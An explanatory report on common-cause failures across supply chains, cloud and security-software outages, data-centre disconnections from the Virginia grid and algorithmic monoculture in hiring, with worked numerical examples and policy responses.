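Total industrial production fell by only 0.5%. Japan had enough intermediate chemicals in stock for 1.8 months, and a government official quoted in VOI's *Hormuz Strait Disrupted, Japanese Industrial Production Declined* said shipments of the main petrochemicals had stayed at the previous year's level. Companies used the time to find other supplies. In April, ethylene plants ran at 67.3% of capacity, a new low, but the industry association reported higher production of polyethylene and polypropylene.

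Some help went to suppliers' suppliers. Japanese companies buy plastics from Vietnam, which was struggling to obtain crude oil. IISD's *How the Hormuz Blockade Hit Asia* reports that the Japanese refiner Idemitsu Kosan committed to supply it with 4 million barrels.

Malaysian manufacturers reported faring worse. In an industry survey covered in Malay Mail's *From plastics to palm oil* (2026), 48.2% of firms had reduced output or suspended product lines, and 8.2% held less than two weeks of critical supplies. Many were looking for new suppliers in China, India and Japan, but customers and regulators must first approve a new source, which can take a long time. The firms were describing their own situation during a crisis, and an industry federation has an interest in drawing attention to its members' troubles.

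### What the model leaves out

Stocks did most of the work in Japan, and Elliott and colleagues' basic model has none. It also gives prices a limited role. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, buyers who can manage with less use less, and sellers elsewhere have a reason to send more. (This works only if the goods can cross borders, which export bans on food, for instance, prevent.)

Elliott and colleagues show that the threshold would disappear in a market where every firm could find suppliers that were able to produce, and only delivery might fail. With two inputs, two suppliers for each and x at 0.80, firms could make 92% of products however long the chain was. The researchers argue that their main result still holds if failures are partial or if imperfect substitutes exist, but they assume that no such market exists for specialised parts.

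That assumption suits aircraft engines better than polyethylene, which many companies make to similar standards. The Japanese figures are therefore a weak test of the model. They also cover only the first months of a long disruption. *Renewed Hostilities in the Strait of Hormuz Threaten to Compound Global Supply* (Malawista, 2026) reported in July that fighting had resumed before supply chains had absorbed the full effects of the earlier conflict. The model is most relevant to specialised inputs in the period after stocks run out and before new suppliers are ready.

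### What each remedy does to the threshold

The formula can also be used to compare remedies, including stocks. If a firm whose suppliers of an input have all failed can cover the shortage from stock with probability s, then with two suppliers the chance that it lacks the input falls from (1 − xr)² to (1 − s)(1 − xr)².

| Conditions | Threshold for x | Products made at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
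| Two inputs, two suppliers each | 0.844 | 79% |
| Two inputs, three suppliers each | 0.647 | 68% |
| Three inputs, two suppliers each | 0.904 | 88% |
| Ten inputs, two suppliers each | 0.974 | 97% |
| Ten inputs, three suppliers each | 0.867 | 92% |
| Two inputs, two suppliers each, stocks cover 10% of shortages | 0.819 | 74% |
| Two inputs, two suppliers each, stocks cover 25% of shortages | no sudden drop | – |

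Adding another supplier for each input lowers the threshold most, provided that the suppliers fail independently. If two suppliers depend on the same strait, having both is little better than having one when the strait closes. With only one supplier per input, a long chain fails at any x below 1. Complicated products are the most worrying case in the table because there would be almost no warning in production figures. With ten inputs and two suppliers for each, firms can still make 97% of products at the threshold.

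Small stocks lower the threshold only slightly, but larger ones remove the sudden drop. With a quarter of shortages covered and x at 0.80, firms could make 86% of products, compared with none in an endless chain without stocks. When the stocks run out, the threshold returns to 0.844. Stocks also tie up money, a cost that finance chiefs were facing in August 2026, according to *Strait of Hormuz Forces Inventory Increase—at a Price* (Daly, 2026). A substitute that a firm can buy on the open market has the same effect in the formula as a stock that never runs out.

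Shortening a supply chain does not change the threshold, because the formula assumes an endless chain, but it leaves fewer tiers over which losses can build up. With x at 0.75, a three-tier chain can still make 69% of products, while a ten-tier chain can make almost none. Chains cannot always be shortened, because many firms supply one another in loops. In Hungary, 26% of firms belong to a group in which each depends on all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Redesigning a product to need two specialised inputs instead of three does lower the threshold, from 0.904 to 0.844.

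These gains depend on firms not taking less care in response. Elliott and colleagues find that subsidizing more reliable links lets more firms produce but can leave the network just as close to the threshold. Firms could also offset a lower threshold by taking less care, much as power companies use up spare capacity when blackouts are rare.

Diem and colleagues propose concentrating on the few firms that matter most, which could hold compulsory stocks and have at least one backup supplier for every critical product. This would also make the small companies that supply them much less dangerous, and it would cost little compared with protecting a whole economy. A government would have to repeat the calculation often, because 12 of the 32 riskiest Hungarian firms in 2016 had left the group by 2017. It would also need data from abroad, since Hungary's domestic tax records could not reveal a dependence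 like Japan's on Gulf oil.

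## The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages: many services on the same software

When shared software stops, the work that depends on it usually stops at once, because a firm cannot stockpile a running computer service. Japanese chemical companies, by contrast, had weeks of material in stock when the Strait of Hormuz closed.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Each computer failed independently, but the cause was the same. On 20 October 2025, a timing fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, made one database service unreachable. Other services that relied on it then failed too. Amazon restored the database in under three hours, but the outage lasted more than fourteen.

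### One file and 8.5 million crashes

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new versions first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It skipped these stages for small files describing suspicious behaviour, so that it could respond quickly to new threats.

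In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code that ran these rules supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first four rules all had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the program never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that the automatic checker was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 values would be there. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field. The program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

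CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were offline for those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines. But withdrawing the file did little for machines that had already crashed. Because Falcon loads early when Windows starts, many of them crashed again at every restart, and technicians had to repair them one by one. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

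Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) lists airlines, banks, media and healthcare among the sectors disrupted. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of Windows machines had crashed, but many of these belonged to large organisations that run essential services.

The CrowdStrike outage was almost purely a common-cause failure, so slowing the spread between machines would have achieved nothing. A spare Windows computer running Falcon was little help either, since it had probably received the same file.

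### How Amazon's database lost its address

Before a program can contact a cloud service, it has to look up the service's numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. Amazon's customers and many of its other services use a database called DynamoDB. In Northern Virginia, a program called the Planner regularly produces new lists of addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these lists into effect. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

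AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two of these copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one at the database's main address.
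4. The second Enactor deleted that old list, although it was now in use.

This left the database's main entry empty, and new connections failed. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another list, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. This sequence could not have occurred with a single Enactor, which fits Charles Perrow's argument that safety devices add interactions of their own. But a single Enactor would have had no backup, and the three copies may well have prevented other outages.

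| Hours and minutes from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The database's address entry becomes empty |
| 0:50 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:37 | The address records are complete again, and connections recover over the next 15 minutes |
| 4:26 | Engineers cut the work reaching the system that manages Amazon's servers and start restarting parts of it |
| 5:40 | That system has re-established contact with every server |
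| 9:48 | Engineers switch off a safety mechanism that is removing healthy capacity |
| 10:48 | New virtual servers start normally again |
| 14:32 | The main outage ends |

About four fifths of the outage happened after the database was reachable again. Amazon's virtual servers run on physical machines, which a management system has to check every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so while the database was unreachable they failed, and the system gradually lost its "leases" on the machines. Virtual servers already running kept working, but the system could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

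When the database returned, the management system tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that each attempt timed out before it could finish and went back in the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several other measures before reducing the incoming work and restarting machines to empty the queues.

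The delays then spread to the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. Some new servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed automatic health checks even when the equipment was working. The checks repeatedly removed and restored capacity. This slowed the checking system itself, which triggered another safety mechanism that removed more capacity. As in the Iberian blackout, protective systems disconnected equipment that could still work.

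The Amazon outage affected online video games, businesses and transport firms, according to Khaleej Times's *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026). Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on Amazon's software heard busy tones or silence. Amazon did not finish restoring one group of customer databases until the following day.

### Why repairing the fault was not enough

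A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for such failures, based on years of experience running large computer systems. The collapse of the server-management system in AWS's 2025 outage closely matches this description, though AWS does not use the term for it.

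Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. If a user's program gets no answer within one second, it tries again, up to twice. Then the server stops for five seconds. It receives 70 requests in the first second, 140 in the second, and 210 in each of the last three, because retries from the previous two seconds arrive along with the new requests. When the server starts working again, 840 requests are waiting.

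The server handles 100 requests a second, so a new request now waits more than eight seconds, but the program that sent it gives up after one. Every answer comes too late, and programs retry each request twice. These retries keep the load at 210 requests a second even though the server is working perfectly, and the queue grows by 110 requests each second.

The retries could not cause this if the server didn't also waste work on expired requests. If it discarded those requests and gave 100 useful answers a second, fewer programs would need to try again, and the load would fall back below 100 within seconds.

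Without that change, an operator has to reduce the load. Each new request arrives three times, so the operator must admit fewer than 33 new requests a second, less than half the normal number, until the queue has cleared. If the load had been 33 or below before the fault, the server would have recovered without help. Between 33 and 100, the server works normally, but a brief fault can leave it overloaded even after the fault ends.

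*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls this condition "vulnerable" and notes that operators choose it because it is efficient. In the paper's example, a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores copies of common answers, handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. On ordinary days the cache makes the service faster and cheaper to run, much as running power lines closer to their limits makes a grid cheaper to run.

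Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by shedding load, for example by rejecting some requests. The longest outage lasted just over three days.

These figures do not show how often metastable failures happen, because companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents, and Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement where a report gave little detail. But Amazon had seen this pattern before. Two of its four cases, from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* in September 2015 and AWS (2021), were in the same region as the 2025 outage, and the 2015 failure began in the same database service.

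Brooker (2021), an engineer, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they had overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, healthcare and operations research already knew of similar problems. The specialists' earlier knowledge makes it more likely that the mechanism is general, and gives large services somewhat less excuse for having no recovery procedure.

### Fewer outages, all at the same time

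A large cloud provider can afford specialist staff, spare data centres and constant monitoring, so it may well be more reliable than a customer's own servers. But when many customers move to the same provider, a single failure there can disrupt all of them at once.

Suppose 1,000 firms run their own servers, and each is down for 20 hours a year at random times. On average, just over two are down at any moment, and ten or more are down at once for about an hour a year. If all of them move to one provider that is down for 5 hours a year, each firm's downtime falls by three quarters, but all 1,000 are down at the same time for those 5 hours.

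Sharing the provider reduces total downtime from 20,000 firm-hours a year to 5,000. Sharing is worse for society only if an hour's outage does more than four times as much harm per firm when everyone is down than when one firm is down alone. For 1,000 online shops, that seems unlikely, since most purchases can wait a few hours. For 1,000 banks or hospitals it is much more plausible, because people normally cope with one institution's failure by going to another. Sharing also lets one expert team repair everyone's service at once, a benefit the calculation leaves out. CrowdStrike's customers did not have this benefit, because each had to repair its own computers.

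A failure at Google's cloud service in London on 20 October 2026 showed that many institutions can depend on the same site. A power disruption hit one of the region's zones, and according to Google Cloud (2026), the main effects lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. Customers of Revolut, Lloyds and HSBC had trouble with their banking services. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) reports that the video system for remote court appearances across England and Wales was also down all morning.

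Customers have few alternatives of similar size. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Khaleej Times, says only Google, Microsoft and Amazon can handle businesses' data on a large scale in Britain. Regulators have responded by supervising the suppliers as well as the banks. The Business Times's *Google Cloud services down in UK* reports that Britain designated four technology companies as critical suppliers to its financial sector in July 2026, and that the EU had designated 19 the year before. Supervision can make providers more careful, but it doesn't reduce the banks' dependence on them.

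### Staged updates, retry limits and separate regions

Staged updates are the most direct protection against a mistake like CrowdStrike's. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company could have stopped the release there. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages, waiting before each expansion, and it lets customers decide when and where to install them.

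A staged release works only if the fault appears in the early stages. The code with the missing value had gone through a staged release in February without problems, because no rule yet used the 21st field. Stages also delay protection against attacks, so companies have a reason to shorten or skip them in an emergency.

Engineers commonly use back-off rules, which make programs wait before retrying, to limit metastable failures. In the example with the stopped server, suppose each program waits a random time of up to two minutes. The retries from the five-second fault then add only about ten requests a second, and the server catches up. But back-off spreads out the retries without reducing their number, so if the fault lasts an hour, retries of earlier requests keep arriving while new requests fail, and the load still climbs to 210 requests a second.

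A cap on retries is stronger. If retries can never exceed 10% of new requests, the load cannot rise above 77, and the queue from the five-second fault clears in under 20 seconds. However, more users see an error message, including some whose next attempt would have succeeded. If the server's operator has no control over the users' programs, it has to reject excess requests itself. Amazon plans a similar limit for one of its systems, based on the length of the queue. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once when health checks fail, a safeguard that the Spanish grid's separately owned power plants did not have.

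Engineers can also look for these weaknesses in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing mathematics, simulations and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. It is not yet known whether the method can work for a system as large and changeable as Amazon's. Amazon is adding tests of the recovery process that failed.

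Running a service in several regions protects it against the loss of any one of them. During the Amazon outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage revived debate among engineers about whether to use several regions or leave the public cloud.

But the regions were not fully separate. Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because every region relied on the identity system in Virginia. The support website switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users. A system that held account information was returning invalid responses, and the site's designers had planned only for it to stop responding.

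Backup sites also need enough spare capacity for the work they take over, just as parallel power lines do. In London in 2026, the damage from the first fault stayed within one zone, but moving work out of that zone temporarily slowed services and raised error rates across the rest of the region.

### How AI changes the exposure

All three outages were accidents. Financial authorities now worry that frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, will make it easier to break shared software deliberately. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities internationally. In a letter published on 31 August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", according to the FSB's summary (2026).

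Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, considers cyber risk the most immediate concern about these models. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had set out the reasoning earlier in the year. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) warns mainly about how quickly and widely AI can find flaws, rather than about any new kind of attack. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that this makes it more likely that weaknesses in several widely used systems will be found and attacked at the same time. When every bank uses the same software, a flaw in it is a potential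 common cause of failure that endangers all of them rather than just one.

Defenders can use the same models, and shared software also helps them because one fix can protect every user. In the long run, cheap and thorough searches for flaws could make widely used software much safer. The danger is greatest before then, while people are finding old flaws faster than organisations can install the fixes.

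Suppose customers take 14 days to install a fix, and attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw once it is known. Those customers are safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the same 14-day schedule leaves customers exposed for 11 days. Organisations with old equipment, or systems they can rarely switch off, would be exposed for longer.

Installing fixes faster is also risky, because a faulty update can crash the machines that receive it, as CrowdStrike's did. ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) reports that Bailey expects more vulnerabilities and faster patching. If one update in 5,000 causes a crash, a supplier that issues 500 updates a year will cause one about once a decade, and a supplier that issues 5,000 will cause one about once a year. AI could therefore lead to more outages even if no attack succeeds.

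Releasing updates in short stages would avoid much of this. The July 2024 file crashed computers so soon after they received it that an hour's trial on a few machines would probably have revealed the fault. An hour's delay matters little when attackers need days, but if AI reduces that time to hours, suppliers will find it much harder to decide whether to delay an update for testing.

The FSB (2026) press release on the letter calls for safe and responsible release of AI models, resilient technology suppliers and financial firms that can restore their services quickly. Careful release could give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, but this advantage lasts only until somebody else offers a similar model with fewer restrictions. The IMF's May analysis discusses one such case, the controlled release of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview.

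Recovery matters because a technical failure can turn into a financial one. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech by the head of the EU's authority for failing banks, describes a bank whose data become unreliable while customers are withdrawing their money. The authorities would have to decide whether the bank was failing, without knowing how much cash it had. Its position could get worse while they waited for good data, but if they acted at once, they might close a bank that only needed its computers repaired.

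In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) asks central banks to get a clearer view of how financial firms use AI and what they depend on. A clearer view of dependencies would be useful for ordinary software too. Amazon's customers in other parts of the world could hardly have planned for the loss of an identity system in Virginia if they did not know they were using it.

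## Data centres leaving the Virginia power grid, 2024–2026

Amazon's outage of October 2025 began in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Together, these sites now draw enough power to disturb the grid they depend on. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a power line there failed, and data centres drawing about 3,800 MW switched from the grid to their own generators within two minutes. That was 22% of demand in the area served by the utility Dominion Energy.

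The event began with a routine fault that the grid's protective equipment handled correctly. It was the largest of its kind that PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, had experienced. There was no blackout, and PJM returned to within its control limits in nine minutes, less than the thirty the rules allow.

### Why data centres switch to backup power

When a power line short-circuits, the voltage dips across the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. The dip makes lights flicker in houses. It could also crash servers and stop cooling equipment in data centres, so these sites have batteries that take over at once and diesel generators that can run for much longer.

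Nobody can tell from a single voltage dip whether a long outage will follow. Many backup systems therefore count the dips and switch the site to its generators if several come close together. Suppose, for illustration, that an unnecessary switch costs $5,000 in fuel and staff time, and that facing an outage with drained batteries costs $5 million. Switching is then worthwhile if the chance of such an outage is above one in a thousand.

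That calculation leaves out the effect on the grid, which is small for one site. A data centre drawing 100 MW accounts for about a thousandth of PJM's demand on a summer morning. But a single voltage dip reaches every site in the area at the same moment, and sites with similar settings will disconnect together. This works like a common-cause failure, although nothing at the data centres has broken.

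PJM thinks the settings are too sensitive. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said data centres should not disconnect when the grid clears a fault normally. He compared them to wind and solar plants, many of which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because their settings were also too sensitive.

### The morning of 22 July 2026

The 230 kV line that failed had paired conductors. At 07:56 one conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Breakers cut off the short circuit in two or three cycles of the alternating current, which is at most 0.05 seconds.

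The breakers then reconnected the line automatically, as designed, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear once the current stops. This fault remained, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The times below come from *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), which includes Dominion's preliminary findings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, reconnects at once and trips again |
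| 07:56:25–07:56:30 | Breakers at each end reconnect the line in turn and trip again |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 07:57:25–07:57:30 | The breakers try once more, then stay open |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 MW leave |
| 07:57:40–07:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect |
| 07:59:05–07:59:55 | Two shunt reactors connect |
| 08:06 | PJM is back within its control limits |

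Losing so much demand left the grid with too much generation, and its frequency rose from about 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz. The voltage also rose, as it did in Spain in 2025, because lines carrying less current absorb less reactive power. According to PJM, this high voltage caused the second group of data centres to leave the grid.

Disconnecting capacitors and connecting reactors then helped lower the voltage. Some of the capacitors tripped automatically, whereas Spain's operators had to switch their reactors by hand. Power stations near the data centres also absorbed reactive power. PJM reduced generation to match the lower demand, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

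The two groups add up to 4,069 MW, more than the fall in demand that either company measured. Dominion's area lost 3,869 MW and PJM's whole territory lost 3,779 MW. Neither company has explained the difference. Before the second group left, some sites may have returned or other customers may have started using more power.

### Did the disconnections spread?

The second group totalled 1,099 MW, about 0.37 times the first group's 2,970 MW. If the first group caused the second to leave, 0.37 is a rough branching ratio for one step, well below 1, the level at which a cascade can keep growing.

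But repeated voltage dips may also have caused some of the second group to leave. The breakers reconnected the faulty line twice more in the 15 seconds before that group left, and each attempt would have produced a new dip. Dominion preliminarily concluded that the data centres left during these attempts, but did not separate the two groups. A site that switches after a certain number of dips could have left at 07:57:40 even if no other site had. If any did, less than 1,099 MW left because of the high voltage, and the true ratio is below 0.37.

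The timing is also unclear. PJM measured that its total demand had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion says the second group left. The two companies' clocks or measurements may differ, or the first group may have been larger than 2,970 MW. Until they publish an explanation, 0.37 is only a rough guide.

Even an accurate ratio would not show how large the next cascade might be. If each group had caused another 0.37 times its size, a third group of about 400 MW would have followed, and the total would have approached 4,700 MW. Neither company reports a third group. The ratio also depends on the starting voltage. On a night when the lines are lightly loaded and the voltage is already near the sites' upper limits, the same first loss could cause many more sites to disconnect.

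### Two smaller events, and a much larger load

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects lines from voltage surges, failed in northern Virginia, and about 1,500 MW of data centre demand left the grid. POWER's *Ride-Through*, a trade magazine commentary, says the official investigation found that the customers' own protection systems, not the utility's equipment, had caused all of the loss. A similar amount of demand left the grid on 17 February 2025.

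The 2026 event was about two and a half times as large. Three events are too few to establish how often this happens, but the amount of demand that could disconnect is growing. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computational loads, its term for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of at least 50 MW, and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). One fault will not affect all of them, because the voltage dip it causes weakens with distance. A cluster of sites like the one in northern Virginia is the worst arrangement because a single dip can reach many of them at once.

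Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a power station or a line. They have much less experience with customers disconnecting a thousand megawatts or more of demand after a fault that should have been harmless. The N-1 test checks whether the grid can withstand the loss of any single component. Planners can therefore find that the grid passes this test for a line failure and still miss the failure's largest consequence, if nobody has told them how the data centres will respond.

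PJM's assessment became more severe over the year. In August it said the grid had suffered no significant effects on reliability. In November, when it was asking for new powers, it said such events "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". Both statements can be true, because PJM was describing the outcome in August and the risk in November, but the measured effects on 22 July support the August statement.

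### Power swings during AI training

Data centres can also disturb the grid when there is no fault. To train a large AI model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, then calculate again. Their power use rises and falls together, sometimes within a second or so.

Ordinary demand is much smoother than demand from synchronised training because its variations mostly cancel out. Suppose the demand from each of 1,000 server racks varies by 50 kW up or down. If the racks vary independently, their total demand typically varies by about √1,000 × 50 kW, or 1.6 MW. Synchronised training removes this averaging, which grid operators normally rely on, and if all the racks move in step, the total varies by 50 MW.

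The danger from swings in electricity demand depends on their frequency as well as their size. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from California's grid operator, considers limits on two kinds of cycling. Slow cycling can amplify oscillations between distant regions, like the one between Iberia and eastern Europe that began about 14 minutes before the Spanish blackout. Faster cycling can match a frequency at which a generator's shaft naturally twists. Small pushes at that frequency add up and can eventually damage the shaft.

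NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports large reductions in demand and significant oscillations that develop in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses" (*Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). Dozens of scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have also warned that AI power swings can physically damage grid equipment, in a paper cited by Marshall (2026) in *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*.

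There is less evidence of harm from the power swings caused by AI training than from sudden disconnections, and NERC's plan describes no blackout caused by AI training. The Virginia events should not count as evidence of such harm, because the sites were reacting to a fault on the grid and neither PJM nor Dominion has said how many of them were running AI. Operators can smooth the swings with batteries, or by running meaningless calculations on the chips during pauses, which wastes electricity.

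### From advice to binding rules

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level of warning, for only the third time in its history. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies. These include collecting the settings of data centres' backup systems, studying how much demand might leave the grid after a fault, installing recorders, testing new sites before connecting them, and setting up ways to instruct data centres in an emergency.

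The alert addresses power swings by asking for each site's fastest expected change in demand, in megawatts per minute. That figure gives little information about a swing that reverses every second. More usefully, the alert asks whether a site will train AI models and recommends a new review when a site's use changes significantly.

Grid companies had to respond to the alert by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the advice. The alert placed no obligations on the data centres.

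On 16 July, six days before the large event in Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write binding standards. According to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), the order gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to file the first standards, along with rules requiring data centres to register with it, and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for further standards. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) notes that the order made NERC's self-imposed schedule a legal requirement and opened the way to holding data centres directly accountable.

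NERC's first standards leave out a minimum requirement for ride-through, which would have mattered most on 22 July. Wharton, a PJM manager, said in August that the standards would instead cover connection requirements and the technical data that planners need. He expected NERC to add a ride-through minimum in 2027.

The minimum size for coverage has also risen. In May, NERC was planning to register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV. By October, when the standards passed their final ballot, the thresholds were 50 MW and 100 kV, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Sixty sites of 49 MW would not be covered, although together they would draw about as much as the first group that left in July.

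Texas moved faster, and its grid operator now has a rule that sets the voltage and frequency disturbances large computational loads must ride through. Henry (2026) explains in *Large Load Risk* that the rule also controls how sites return to normal operation, because thousands of megawatts coming back at once would be another shock. The rule took effect in August 2026, and a NERC working group has proposed using it as the basis for a continental standard. Cooper (2026), who heads a power-equipment company, writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open, and takes this as proof that such rules need not slow construction. His company stands to gain from such rules, and there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works at these sites because they have not opened.

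Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November. Rather than wait for NERC's ride-through standard, PJM proposed on 16 November to require new sites of 50 MW or more to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances from 16 January 2027 as a condition of connection. Existing sites would have at least a year longer. PJM's September draft, *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), would also have let it demand faster compliance from an existing site that was making the voltage unstable.

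PJM says its standards would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. But data centres might not comply, just as some Spanish power plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand. The recorders that NERC recommends would at least make such failures easier to detect.

### The data centre operators' case

The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, told Marshall that any standards should reflect what data centre equipment can and cannot do, and should not single out one industry. Its members have some reason to worry, because staying connected during a disturbance exposes cooling equipment and power supplies to abnormal voltage, and batteries wear out faster if they have to bridge more dips. Changing a setting may be cheap, but replacing equipment in a working data centre is expensive, and the operator would pay for a benefit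 that goes mostly to other users of the grid. The coalition gave no cost estimate, so the size of the burden is hard to judge.

The coalition also said in May that better communication had "greatly reduced" these events in Virginia and in some cases eliminated them, but the largest one occurred eleven weeks later. The coalition said it knew of no such events caused by data centres in Texas, where NERC has reported some. Both may be right, because NERC's published review of sudden load losses in Texas concerned cryptocurrency mines.

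The objection to singling out one industry is weaker. Factories also have equipment that stops when the voltage dips, but few places have thousands of megawatts of it clustered together, with automatic controls that can move all of it off the grid within seconds. Wind and solar plants faced similar demands once there were enough of them to matter, although PJM's 2019 guidelines for them were voluntary.

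A data centre can sometimes protect its servers without leaving the grid for half an hour. Each short circuit on 22 July lasted at most 0.05 seconds, which a data centre's batteries can easily cover. A site could use its batteries during the dip and draw from the grid again as soon as the voltage recovered, keeping its generators for an outage. NERC's working group is drafting a minimum standard for both this kind of recovery and ride-through. Repeated dips are harder to handle because the batteries need time to recharge, and the July fault produced at least six dips in 81 seconds.

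## Many decisions made by the same AI models

Data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid together because their backup systems had similar settings. Organisations that rely on the same AI model can make mistakes together for a similar reason. If a hundred employers screen applicants with one model, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. The reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar models is called algorithmic monoculture. It creates a common cause of failure that is hard to notice, because a model that makes a mistake keeps running as usual.

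### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each firm takes the highest-ranked applicant still available, using either its own ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both.

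Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each firm's recruiters independently recognise her 60% of the time. The algorithm recognises her 80% of the time, but when it misses her, every firm using it does too.

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Only firm A | 56% | 36% | 92% |
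| Both firms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Firm A does better with the algorithm whether firm B doesn't use it (56% instead of 42%) or does (40% instead of 36%). The same is true for firm B, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 40% instead of the 42% it had when neither used it. The applicant now has only one chance of being noticed, instead of a separate chance with each firm's recruiters.

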